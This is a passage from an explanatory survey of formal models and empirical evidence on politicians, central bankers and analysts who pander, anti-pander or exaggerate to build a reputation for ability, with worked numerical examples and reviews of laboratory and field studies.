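Whatever the truth, the official does at least as well by acting as if the world has changed. Every official therefore does so, half of their decisions are wrong, and voters learn nothing about ability. If voters see only whether the decision was right, a right decision earns the official a reputation of 0.6 and a wrong one earns 0.4. Officials then follow their signals and are right five times out of eight, and voters learn something about who is able.

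The direction of the distortion depends on which signal able officials receive more often than weak ones. For each policy, Prat's condition multiplies the probability that the policy is right by the able official's advantage in recognising that it is, then compares the two results. Suppose keeping the flood budget is right 70% of the time. If able officials are 10 percentage points more accurate than weak ones in both cases, keeping the budget looks smart (0.07 against 0.03) and officials are tempted to pander. If their advantage is still 10 points when the budget should stay the same but 30 points when it should rise, raising it looks smart (0.09 against 0.07) and officials are tempted to anti-pander.

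Hiding the decision removes the temptation to pander or anti-pander, because reputation then depends only on being right. This also holds in the earlier illustrations where politicians know their own ability. Weak politicians with 70% accurate signals pandered and those with 55% accurate signals anti-pandered, but in both cases the honest choice is most likely to be right.

Secrecy suits advice and deliberation better than policy itself, because residents will almost certainly notice a flood budget. Prat's examples of secrecy include the closed meetings of the Council of the European Union and the exemption of pre-decision documents from many freedom of information laws. He also finds that the case for showing voters the decision gets stronger as they become more likely to see the result. An official who copies the choice smart officials tend to make fails more often than one whose own information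 supported it, and those failures count against the official when voters can see the results.

### Commentary in the press

Journalists can give voters some evidence about the state of the world before the final result is known. Scott Ashworth and Kenneth Shotts (2010) ask whether informative media commentary reduces politicians' incentives to pander. In *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing*, Fox and Stephenson (2011) note that the media in Ashworth and Shotts's model can send voters a signal about the state but cannot change the policy.

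Two level races from earlier sections show what such a signal can do if the commentator reports it honestly. The first, with a prior of 0.7 and engineers who are right 80% of the time, led to pandering. The second, with a prior of 0.6 and engineers who are right 55% of the time, led to anti-pandering. The table covers weak incumbents whose engineers advise raising the budget.

| Commentator is right | First race: ignore this sound advice (pandering) | Second race: follow this unsound advice (anti-pandering) |
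|---|---|---|
| No commentary | 21% | 82% |
| 60% of the time | 10% | 64% |
| 80% of the time | 0% | 31% |
| 90% of the time | 0% | 15% |

Pandering ends once the commentator is as reliable as the voters' prior. Voters then re-elect an incumbent only if the commentator agrees with him, so he does best to follow his engineers, whose advice best predicts what the commentator will say. A commentator who sometimes makes mistakes reduces anti-pandering but doesn't end it. If no weak incumbent ever raised the budget, an increase would prove ability, and voters would re-elect the incumbent even if the commentator objected, so weak incumbents would start raising it again.

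### Voters who decide when to check

Voters may not read the information available to them. In Devdariani and Hirsch's model, a voter decides, after seeing the policy, whether to make the effort to learn if it was right. A rational voter does this only when the answer could change her vote. If she plans to keep the incumbent, she looks for evidence that the policy failed, and if she plans to replace him, she looks for evidence that it succeeded.

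This selective attention can create pandering where there was none. Suppose the engineers in the first flood-budget race are now right 75% of the time, and the probability of high ability is 0.5 for the incumbent and 0.4 for the challenger. That lead is large enough that voters who cannot check results re-elect the incumbent whatever he does, so he follows his engineers. If a right policy is worth 1, voters who expect him to be honest gain about 0.023 from checking an increase but only 0.005 from checking an unchanged budget, because an unchanged budget is less likely to be a mistake.

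If checking costs more than 0.023, voters never check and the incumbent is honest. If it costs less than 0.005, they always check, and he is honest because only the right policy will get him reelected. At a cost of 0.01, voters would investigate an increase but accept an unchanged budget, so a low-ability incumbent has a reason to keep the budget unchanged and avoid scrutiny. In equilibrium, when advised to raise it, he leaves it unchanged 38% of the time. Voters are then slightly worse off than if they could never check, since they lose more from worse policy than they gain from choosing better incumbents. A subsidy that made political news somewhat cheaper could therefore hurt them, while one that made it very cheap would help.

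The harm depends on how accurate the weak incumbent's information is. With these priors, once his engineers are right more than about 80% of the time, even one-sided attention reduces pandering or leaves it unchanged, because he is then confident enough in an increase to risk the check.

Voters' choices about when to check a policy's results never lead to fake leadership, in which a weak incumbent gambles on an unpopular policy he believes is wrong. An incumbent who is behind wants voters to check, and voters who plan to replace him are more inclined to check the popular policy because it is more likely to have succeeded. An incumbent who is ahead wants voters not to check, and voters who plan to keep him are more inclined to check the unpopular policy. Both incumbents therefore have an electoral reason to prefer the popular policy. In a close race, the incumbent would gain most from the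 unpopular policy if voters always checked, but then he could win only by being right.

This result assumes, like the original pandering model, that a weak incumbent's signal is more reliable than the prior. If it is less reliable, the voters' rule for paying attention suggests that some anti-pandering would remain. If weak incumbents never chose the unpopular policy, voters would gain nothing by checking it, so a weak incumbent could safely bluff by choosing it.

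### A legal limit on how far an executive can go

A legal limit could prevent overreaction directly. Bils adds a cap on how large a change an executive can make in either direction. A useful cap has to be below the voters' threshold, because a higher one prevents only large changes that informed incumbents know to be right.

A cap below the threshold reduces what an uninformed incumbent loses by bluffing. When the threshold is 2, she loses 4 in squared error, as much as a second term is worth to her. With a cap of 1, she loses 1. If the race is level or the incumbent is ahead, every uninformed incumbent bluffs by moving to the cap. Informed incumbents also move to the cap, whether they know that 0.2 or 3 is right. Voters learn nothing from this and re-elect them all. If the incumbent starts behind, uninformed incumbents bluff only some of the time, and voters sometimes replace incumbents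 who move to the cap.

The table gives voters' expected loss over two terms in the level race with an office benefit of 4.5.

| Largest change allowed | Voters' loss |
|---|---|
| No limit, nobody postures | 1.65 |
| No limit, the most posturing voters tolerate | 3.80 |
| 1.9 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 1.78 |
| 0.58 (the best cap) | 1.55 |
| 0 | 2.00 |

A loose cap can be worse for voters than no cap, because it takes away their way of testing whether an incumbent is informed but still allows very bad policy. Bils proves that a cap helps voters only if the office benefit is high enough. In the example, the benefit must exceed about 4.2 if nobody would posture without the cap, or about 1.7 if uninformed incumbents would posture as much as possible. Even with the best cap, voters do worse than they would if an official served both terms without facing an election, which would give an expected loss of 1.

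A legal cap does not reduce pandering, because a politician who panders already stays close to what voters expect. It also forces an informed incumbent to do too little about a severe flood, as she would if she pandered to win re-election.

### Courts that rescue leaders or expose them

Courts can review particular decisions and strike them down. In Fox and Stephenson's model, a leader chooses between a normal policy, which is usually right, and an extraordinary one. Competent leaders know which is right. Incompetent leaders know only what voters know, so they should always choose the normal policy, but some choose the extraordinary one to look competent. A judge who wants the right policy reviews extraordinary measures before the election, using evidence that is less reliable than the prior belief that the normal policy is right.

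Judicial review affects an incompetent leader in two ways. The first is what Fox and Stephenson call the bailout effect: if the court will probably strike down a bad measure, the leader can look bold without living with the consequences. The second is the legitimation effect, in which voters take the ruling as evidence about the leader. Incompetent leaders lose in court more often, so review usually lowers the reputation they can expect from a bold proposal.

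The judge also knows that a competent leader proposes extraordinary measures only when they are justified. If bluffing is rare, she defers to the leader whatever her own evidence suggests. If it is common, she strikes down every extraordinary measure. She follows her own evidence only when the amount of bluffing is between these extremes.

A judge with better evidence can make policy worse. In one of Fox and Stephenson's examples, half of leaders are competent, the normal policy is right 80% of the time, and leaders care mostly about re-election. If the judge's evidence is barely better than a coin toss, the judge always defers, incompetent leaders bluff 12% of the time, and policy is right 86.4% of the time. If the evidence is right 70% of the time, the judge follows it, incompetent leaders bluff 15% of the time, and policy is right 86.3% of the time. Incompetent leaders bluff more with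 the better judge because a bluff cuts their chance of a right outcome only from 80% to 70%, compared with 20% when the judge always defers.

In another example, only a fifth of leaders are competent, and leaders care even more about re-election. The court strikes down every extraordinary measure, which raises the share of right policies from 77% to 80%. But incompetent leaders then propose such measures just as often as competent ones, so voters learn nothing about whom to re-elect.

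Which effect is stronger depends on when the court rules. If it rules after the election, the bailout remains but the legitimation effect disappears, so review encourages bluffing. Review could eliminate bluffing if courts could make extraordinary measures harder to enact, rather than only allowing or forbidding them. Fox and Stephenson also suggest that doctrines under which judges refuse certain cases may serve as a promise not to rescue leaders.

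They expect a similar analysis to hold for pandering, but leave it to later research. One difference is that courts mostly review what governments do, so a leader who panders by leaving the budget alone gives them little to strike down. The bailout effect might then reduce pandering, because it makes an unpopular policy less risky for a leader who thinks it is probably right. But if courts review only unpopular policies, their attention is one-sided, and Devdariani and Hirsch's leading incumbents pander to escape one-sided attention.

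### Acting alone to show skill

Letting voters see a policy's result can itself distort an executive's choice. In Gleason Judd's *Showing Off*, an executive can keep a default policy of known quality or act alone, which produces a policy whose quality equals her skill. Acting alone therefore reveals her skill to voters, while keeping the default reveals little about it.

Suppose skill and quality are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and both terms in office count equally. In her second term, an incumbent with skill *s* will choose the better of her own policy and a new default. That choice is worth (1 + *s*²)/2 on average, while a challenger of unknown skill is worth 2/3. Voters therefore want to keep an incumbent whose skill is above 0.58.

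Suppose the current default has a quality of 0.8 and the incumbent's skill is 0.75. Everyone knows the default is at least as good as anything she is likely to produce. But if she leaves it in place, voters conclude her skill is probably low and replace her. If she acts alone, policy is slightly worse and she wins. She therefore acts alone to show her skill, even if she cares only about policy. Voters gain too, because the better second term is worth more to them than the 0.05 they lose now.

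The benefit of holding office makes showing off a problem for voters. Without that benefit, incumbents with skill between 0.71 and 0.8 show off. With a benefit of 0.1, those with skill as low as 0.65 also show off, and with 0.22 or more, everyone above 0.58 does, although voters would prefer the less skilled among them to leave the default in place and lose. If the default is worse than 0.58, this conflict need not arise, because every incumbent worth keeping can improve on it.

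A rule that barred first-term incumbents from acting alone would stop this, but voters would also lose evidence of the incumbents' skill. Even if the benefit of holding office were large enough to produce the most showing off, the rule would help voters in this example only if the default's quality were above about 0.94.

Showing off resembles anti-pandering, because the executive tries to look able by rejecting the policy that voters know to be better. She need not know anything about the state of the world that they don't. Judd points out that models of pandering can also explain bad unilateral action, but only when voters favour it in advance. The same rule would stop that kind of action too.

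### Weak reforms and rivals who block good ones

Shaver (2025), in *Signaling Ability Through Policy Change*, studies an incumbent who develops a reform, privately learns its quality and decides whether to pass it. Voters see only whether she passes it. The incumbent likes the reform for ideological reasons, so she would pass one somewhat worse than the status quo even with no election ahead. Her ideological gain is the squared distance between the reform and the status quo.

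In this example, half of politicians are able. Able politicians' reforms have an average quality of 1 and weak politicians' reforms have an average quality of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The status quo has a quality of 0. If voters expect a politician to ignore the election, her reputation is as follows.

| Ideological gain from the reform | After passing it | After dropping it |
|---|---|---|
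| 0 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.13 |

Passing a reform she has little ideological reason to want is good evidence of its quality, and dropping one she badly wants is strong evidence that it was poor. An incumbent who trails, and needs a reputation of 0.6 to win, therefore has a reason to pass weak reforms only in the first row. In equilibrium she accepts reforms up to 0.24 worse than the status quo, which lowers her reputation after passing one to exactly 0.6. An incumbent who leads, and needs only 0.2, has the most reason to pass weak reforms in the second row, where dropping the reform would make her lose the election.

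Shaver applies the second case to congressional Republicans' attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017. Senator Chuck Grassley said that he could perhaps give ten reasons not to consider the bill, but that Republicans had campaigned on repeal so often that they had a responsibility to act. The remark fits the model, but a simple wish to keep a promise would explain it equally well.

In *Showing Off*, the distortion arises when the default policy is good. Shaver finds the same for incumbents who trail, but for those who lead, it arises when the default is bad, because failing to replace a bad policy is especially damaging. If voters learn the reform's quality before the election, a similar distortion remains, but the incumbent's ideology no longer affects what voters infer.

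In Shaver's model, the challenger can veto the incumbent's reforms and sees their quality. Because he also wants to win the election, he blocks some reforms that he would otherwise accept. If he is trailing and has little ideological objection, he does so because voters will conclude that the reform was poor. If he is leading and objects strongly, he does so because his consent would be strong evidence of the incumbent's ability.

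The rival's power to veto can even help the incumbent. Winning his consent is better evidence of her ability than passing a reform alone, and failing to win it hurts her less because voters know he had his own reasons to refuse.

The veto stops some reforms that incumbents pass only to impress voters, but it also stops some good ones. It can't stop an incumbent from pandering by keeping a popular status quo, because there is no reform to block. If the popular policy is the reform, the challenger could block a pandering incumbent's reform, but he would do so to win the election, whether or not the reform was a mistake.

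## What experiments and field data show

Researchers have tested models of pandering more directly than models of anti-pandering. The evidence on exaggeration comes mostly from studies of central bankers, financial analysts and laboratory subjects, who are judged by employers, governments or other players rather than voters.

### Laboratory elections

Woon (2014), in *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*, turned Maskin and Tirole's model into a game for 110 people, mostly undergraduates. Each round paired a politician with a voter. The politician learned which of two policies was right and whether she shared the voter's interests, which had an 80% chance. The voter knew only that the popular policy had a 60% chance of being right. The voter saw the politician's choice but not its result, then either kept her or replaced her with a challenger from the same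 pool. Subjects played 30 rounds, half in each role, with randomly chosen partners.

In the experiment, re-election was worth three times as much to a politician as her preferred policy in some sessions and seven times as much in others. In the equilibrium that Maskin and Tirole consider most reasonable, every politician would therefore always choose the popular policy. But congruent politicians who knew that the unpopular policy was right chose the popular one in only 19% of cases. Noncongruent politicians also mostly followed their own preferences and chose the wrong policy for voters 80% of the time.

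Voters re-elected 87% of politicians who chose the popular policy and 55% of those who chose the other. When re-election was worth three times as much as policy, this difference was too small to make pandering worthwhile, since a congruent politician could expect 129 points from pandering and 134 from choosing the right policy. When it was worth seven times as much, the politician could expect about 150 points from pandering and 123 from choosing the right policy. Yet congruent politicians pandered 18% of the time in those sessions and 20% in the others, so they did not respond to the incentive. The stakes may have been too small to matter, because the 27-point gain from pandering was worth 27 cents and only some rounds counted for payment.

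Voters were more lenient than the theory predicts, but they lost little by it. Given the choices subjects actually made, Bayes' rule implies that a politician who picked the unpopular policy had a 75% chance of being congruent, against 80% for the challenger. Replacing her would have gained the voter five points on average. Woon also mentions that some subjects may have re-elected everyone as a favour, since they would soon be politicians themselves.

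Subjects then chose between elections, an official whom nobody could remove, and deciding the policy themselves. In theory, elections were worth 140 points to a voter, the unremovable official 160, and deciding themselves 120. Only about half were willing to give up the power to remove politicians. But politicians pandered so rarely that elections were actually worth about 157 points, so subjects who kept them lost almost nothing.

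The voters in this game never saw results before voting, so they could reward only policy choices. In an earlier experiment, published in 2012, Woon found that voters tended to judge incumbents on past performance even when it would have been more rational to consider which candidate would do better in future. Both experiments concern how ordinary people understand electoral incentives. Professional politicians may understand them better, partly because real elections remove those who don't. In the laboratory, every subject played 15 rounds as a politician regardless of the votes.

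### Presidents and public opinion

In the pandering model of Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, incumbents pander in close races and act on their own information when they are far ahead or far behind. Canes-Wrone and Shotts looked for this pattern among US presidents, using 235 budget issues from 1972 to 1999 on which the public had been polled. According to a Newswise summary of the study, presidents took the popular side 51% of the time overall, more than 90% of the time on health, crime and Social Security, and 32% of the time on defence spending and foreign aid.

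When the next election was far off, a president's approval rating was unrelated to whether he took the popular side. When the election was near, a president became more likely to choose the popular policy as his approval rose toward 50%, and less likely as it rose past 60%, so presidents of average popularity were the most responsive to public opinion.

The pandering model predicted this hump, which would be hard to explain if presidents simply tried harder to please voters whenever they were in trouble. The hump is also evidence against anti-pandering on budget issues, because presidents who defied opinion to look able would have taken the popular side less often in close races. But six presidents held office in those years, so the result rests on few re-election campaigns. A president's approval may also depend partly on the policies he chose. And an incumbent in a close race might follow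 the polls simply because voters like to get what they want, rather than to look competent.

The study compares policy with public opinion, not with what presidents believed, so it does not show which presidents followed opinion against their own judgement. Checking whether a president took the popular side also does not reveal exaggeration. If the public wanted more spending on crime, a president who raised spending by far more than his evidence justified would count as responsive.

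### Why a bold policy does not prove exaggeration

A researcher can't tell whether a policy is exaggerated without knowing what policy the politician's information called for. Suppose voters expect no change in the flood budget, the engineers' signal is as precise as the voters' prior, and a governor raises the budget by 0.7. At least four kinds of governor would do this, so the increase alone doesn't show that the governor exaggerated.

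| Governor | Signal | Policy now | Policy if the signal had the opposite sign | Policy in a last term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with strong evidence | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Exaggerates by 0.2 to look informed | 1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Overconfident, thinks the engineers are 2.3 times as precise as they are | 1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ideological, wants 0.2 more than voters do | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

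Researchers could identify an honest governor by seeing the signal, and an ideological one by comparing increases with cuts. To tell exaggeration from overconfidence, they would need a change in how much the governor gains from a good reputation, because an overconfident governor is just as bold when nobody's opinion matters to her.

Few political settings provide all three comparisons. Laboratory experiments provide the first, because the experimenter assigns the signals. Outside the laboratory, the best substitutes are changes in career incentives that the decision makers did not choose, and decisions whose correct answer later becomes public in the same units as the decision.

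### Votes at the Bank of England

The closest test of the anti-herding model uses votes on British interest rates. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members, five from inside the Bank and four outside experts. In *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?*, Hansen and McMahon (2010) studied its 142 regular meetings from June 1997 to March 2009. Members nearly always voted for no more than two different rates at a meeting. For the prior, they used a survey taken before each meeting, in which financial institutions estimated how likely each rate was.

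Hansen and McMahon separate ideology from information much as the table does. A member who worries less about inflation votes for the lower rate more often whatever the market expects, while a member with private information votes against the market more often, whether it favors the higher or the lower rate. They estimate each group's information as a signal with noise, where less noise means that members voted as if they knew more. The standard deviation of the noise was 1.72 for insiders and 1.03 for outsiders. When the market-implied chance that the higher rate was right was 30%, a new insider had a 3% chance of voting for it and a new outsider had a 15% chance.

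Outsiders who contradict the market might have information the market lacks, or might only want to look as if they do. Hansen and McMahon prove that voting records alone are not enough to distinguish these motives, because members who want a reputation for expertise lean further against the prior. They therefore needed a period in which reputation mattered less.

In January 2000 Willem Buiter, an outside member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, published a letter arguing that outsiders should serve only one term. The government reappointed nobody from the first group of outsiders, and it did not reappoint one until Stephen Nickell in early 2003. If outsiders had been contradicting the market to win a second term, new ones should have done so less in these three years. The estimated noise for outsiders in their first year was 2.70 in this period and 0.88 at other times, so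 they followed the market far more closely when they had little hope of reappointment. New insiders showed no such change.

Levy's model and Prendergast and Stole's model both predict this, and overconfidence or ideology would not explain it unless the government happened to appoint less confident people in those years. That remains possible, because the evidence is thin. Judging by members' dates of service, the estimate for new outsiders in the period of low hopes is based on about 50 votes by five people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −3.76 to 0.11, includes zero.

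Comparing members by background gives some further support. Outsiders from universities, who had academic careers to return to, appeared about equally expert in their votes throughout their terms. Other outsiders appeared more expert at the beginning than at the end. A wish for reappointment could explain this decline, but their outside knowledge could also have gone out of date.

The same votes also show a different kind of signalling. In Hansen and McMahon (2016), *First Impressions Matter*, members were 9 percentage points less likely to vote for the higher rate after their first 18 meetings than during them. According to the estimates, members came to demand more evidence of inflation before voting for the higher rate, but did not seem to know more or less than before. The increase in the evidence they demanded was largest among the members most tolerant of inflation. Hansen and McMahon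 conclude that new members act tough to convince the public that they will keep inflation low, which lowers the inflation people expect.

This resembles over-pandering more than anti-pandering, because members are trying to prove their preferences rather than their knowledge. Unlike the over-pandering of populist politicians, it may do good. In simulations, a committee whose members signalled in this way made an average of 4.0 mistakes in five years, compared with 6.3 for a committee without such signalling.

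According to the abstract of the 2011 version, growing confidence in private information does not explain the shift towards lower rates, and career concerns do not fit the motive for signalling toughness. This is compatible with the 2010 result, which is about outsiders' apparent expertise, but it means that a member's early boldness can have two motives. Members also became 16 percentage points more likely to dissent from the committee's decision once experienced. If members dissented mainly to look able, newcomers would be expected to dissent most.

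A competing explanation is that newcomers are reluctant to disagree with their colleagues. Hansen and McMahon discuss a study of the US Federal Reserve by Johnson and colleagues, which found that regional presidents became tougher on inflation towards the end of their tenure, apparently because they had earlier deferred to the chair. Hansen and McMahon think deference is unlikely to be the main explanation in Britain, where all kinds of members changed their behaviour and approaching the end of a term made no difference.

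### Financial analysts

Analysts who forecast company earnings face no voters, and their forecasts do not change the earnings, so they resemble the advisers in Ottaviani and Sørensen's models more than they resemble governors. They are useful to study because the company later publishes the true figure.

*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) tests analysts' earnings forecasts without needing to know what each analyst knew. It relies on the fact that an honest forecast should be too high about as often as it is too low, whether it lies above or below the consensus. Suppose an analyst's best estimate is 1 above the consensus, with the same uncertainty as a politician in the flood-budget example. If she forecasts 1 above the consensus, earnings fall short of her forecast half the time. If she exaggerates to 1.3, they fall short about 66% of the time, and if she lowers her forecast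 to 0.7, about 34%. Forecasts that overshoot away from the consensus more than half the time are therefore a sign of anti-herding. The test also allows for analysts who share information and for shocks that hit a whole industry at once.

Bernhardt and colleagues found anti-herding, but their test measures only exaggeration, not its cause. An analyst would overshoot in the same way whether she wanted to look able, sincerely overrated her own information, or expected a large reward for being the only person who was right, as in Yoon's model. Experiments by Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that risk tolerance also matters, since people with less of it made less bold forecasts and stayed closer to the consensus.

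The wider evidence is divided. Yoon lists six earlier empirical papers that found herding and three that found anti-herding. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers of brokerage houses as a natural experiment. When more analysts cover a company, their forecasts should be closer together if they want to agree with one another and more spread out if they want to stand apart. The results pointed to an incentive to herd. A 2026 paper, *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior*, finds that analysts herd strongly after moving to a new employer, contrary to Prendergast and Stole's prediction that newcomers exaggerate. It suggests this may be because the new workplace is unfamiliar.

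Clement and Tse (2005) found that analysts' bold forecasts were more accurate than those close to the consensus, and that analysts with a better record and more experience were more likely to make bold forecasts. Like the mutual-fund evidence, this suggests that better-informed people are bolder, but not that they exaggerate.

### Experts in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers know what an expert saw, so they can tell whether she misreports it. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) had 94 participants play a game in which a reporter wanted to look well informed. She saw the colour of a ball's shell and reported a colour, and an evaluator then saw the colour of the ball's hidden core. Half the time the shell was certain to match the core, and otherwise it gave no information. Neither player knew which kind of shell the ball had. The reporter was paid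 more when the evaluator thought it more likely that her information had been good.

When 80% of cores were blue, a reporter who saw an orange shell should still have thought a blue core more likely, with a probability of 57%, so in theory she should report blue. When only 60% were blue, she should have thought an orange core more likely, and there is an equilibrium in which she honestly reports orange. Reporters planned to be honest 37% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second, a small change in the predicted direction. About 41% of reporters misreported most of the time in both cases, 30% were mostly honest in both, and 15% changed as the theory predicts. Meloso and colleagues suggest that dislike of lying explains the consistently honest group.

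Evaluators heavily penalized wrong reports that contradicted expectations. With 60% blue cores, they put the chance that the information was good at 15% after a wrong orange report and 35% after a wrong blue one. They put it at 59% after a correct orange report, only slightly above the 54% after a correct blue one. These judgements are consistent with reporters not knowing how good their information is. In Levy's model, where people do know, someone who contradicts expectations and is wrong still looks better than someone who conforms and is wrong.

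The rules let reporters report blue after seeing orange but not the reverse, so nobody could exaggerate against the prior. The results therefore do not show that people prefer conformity to contradiction. A test of anti-herding would have to allow false reports in both directions and tell reporters how reliable their information was.

Other experiments raise doubts about how much reputation matters. In a laboratory market, Roider and Voskort (2016), in *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets*, found that many investors followed an established trend even when they had no reputation to protect, and that reputational concerns did not seem to add much. Anyone who observed only investors with reputations to protect might have wrongly attributed this behaviour to career concerns. Experiments on committees, such as the one in Renes and Visser (2024), *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets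 That Assess Them*, mainly concern how members influence one another.

### Predictions without a direct test

None of these studies documents an elected politician choosing a bolder policy than her information justified. The empirical papers that cite Levy's 2004 model study groups such as central-bank committees, regulators, investors and sports pollsters. Research on executives who act alone is closer to Bils's model, but Rogowski notes in *Public Opinion and Presidents' Unilateral Policy Agendas* that it has mostly studied institutions, and that work on public opinion has mostly used presidents' popularity. Popularity does not show whether voters took an action as a sign that the president was well informed.

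Bils's central prediction appears to be untested. If voters demand a change of at least a certain size, executives who want re-election should make many changes of exactly that size and very few smaller ones. A researcher could look for this shortage of smaller changes without knowing what the executives knew. Emergency measures that are costly to set up would also make small responses rare, so to support Bils's explanation, the shortage would also have to shrink when executives could not run again.

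The two-candidate model of Kartik and colleagues would be easier to test in a laboratory, where the experimenter would know each candidate's signal and could compare his platform with the unbiased one. Woon's results suggest that subjects might not exaggerate even if it helped them, so the experiment would also need to measure whether voters favoured the more extreme of two honest platforms.

Prendergast and Stole predict that leaders are slow to change course. A test of this would have to separate reluctance to admit a mistake from a sincere belief that the original policy was right. One way would be to compare a leader who made the original decision with a successor from the same party who inherited it, on issues where both received the same new evidence.
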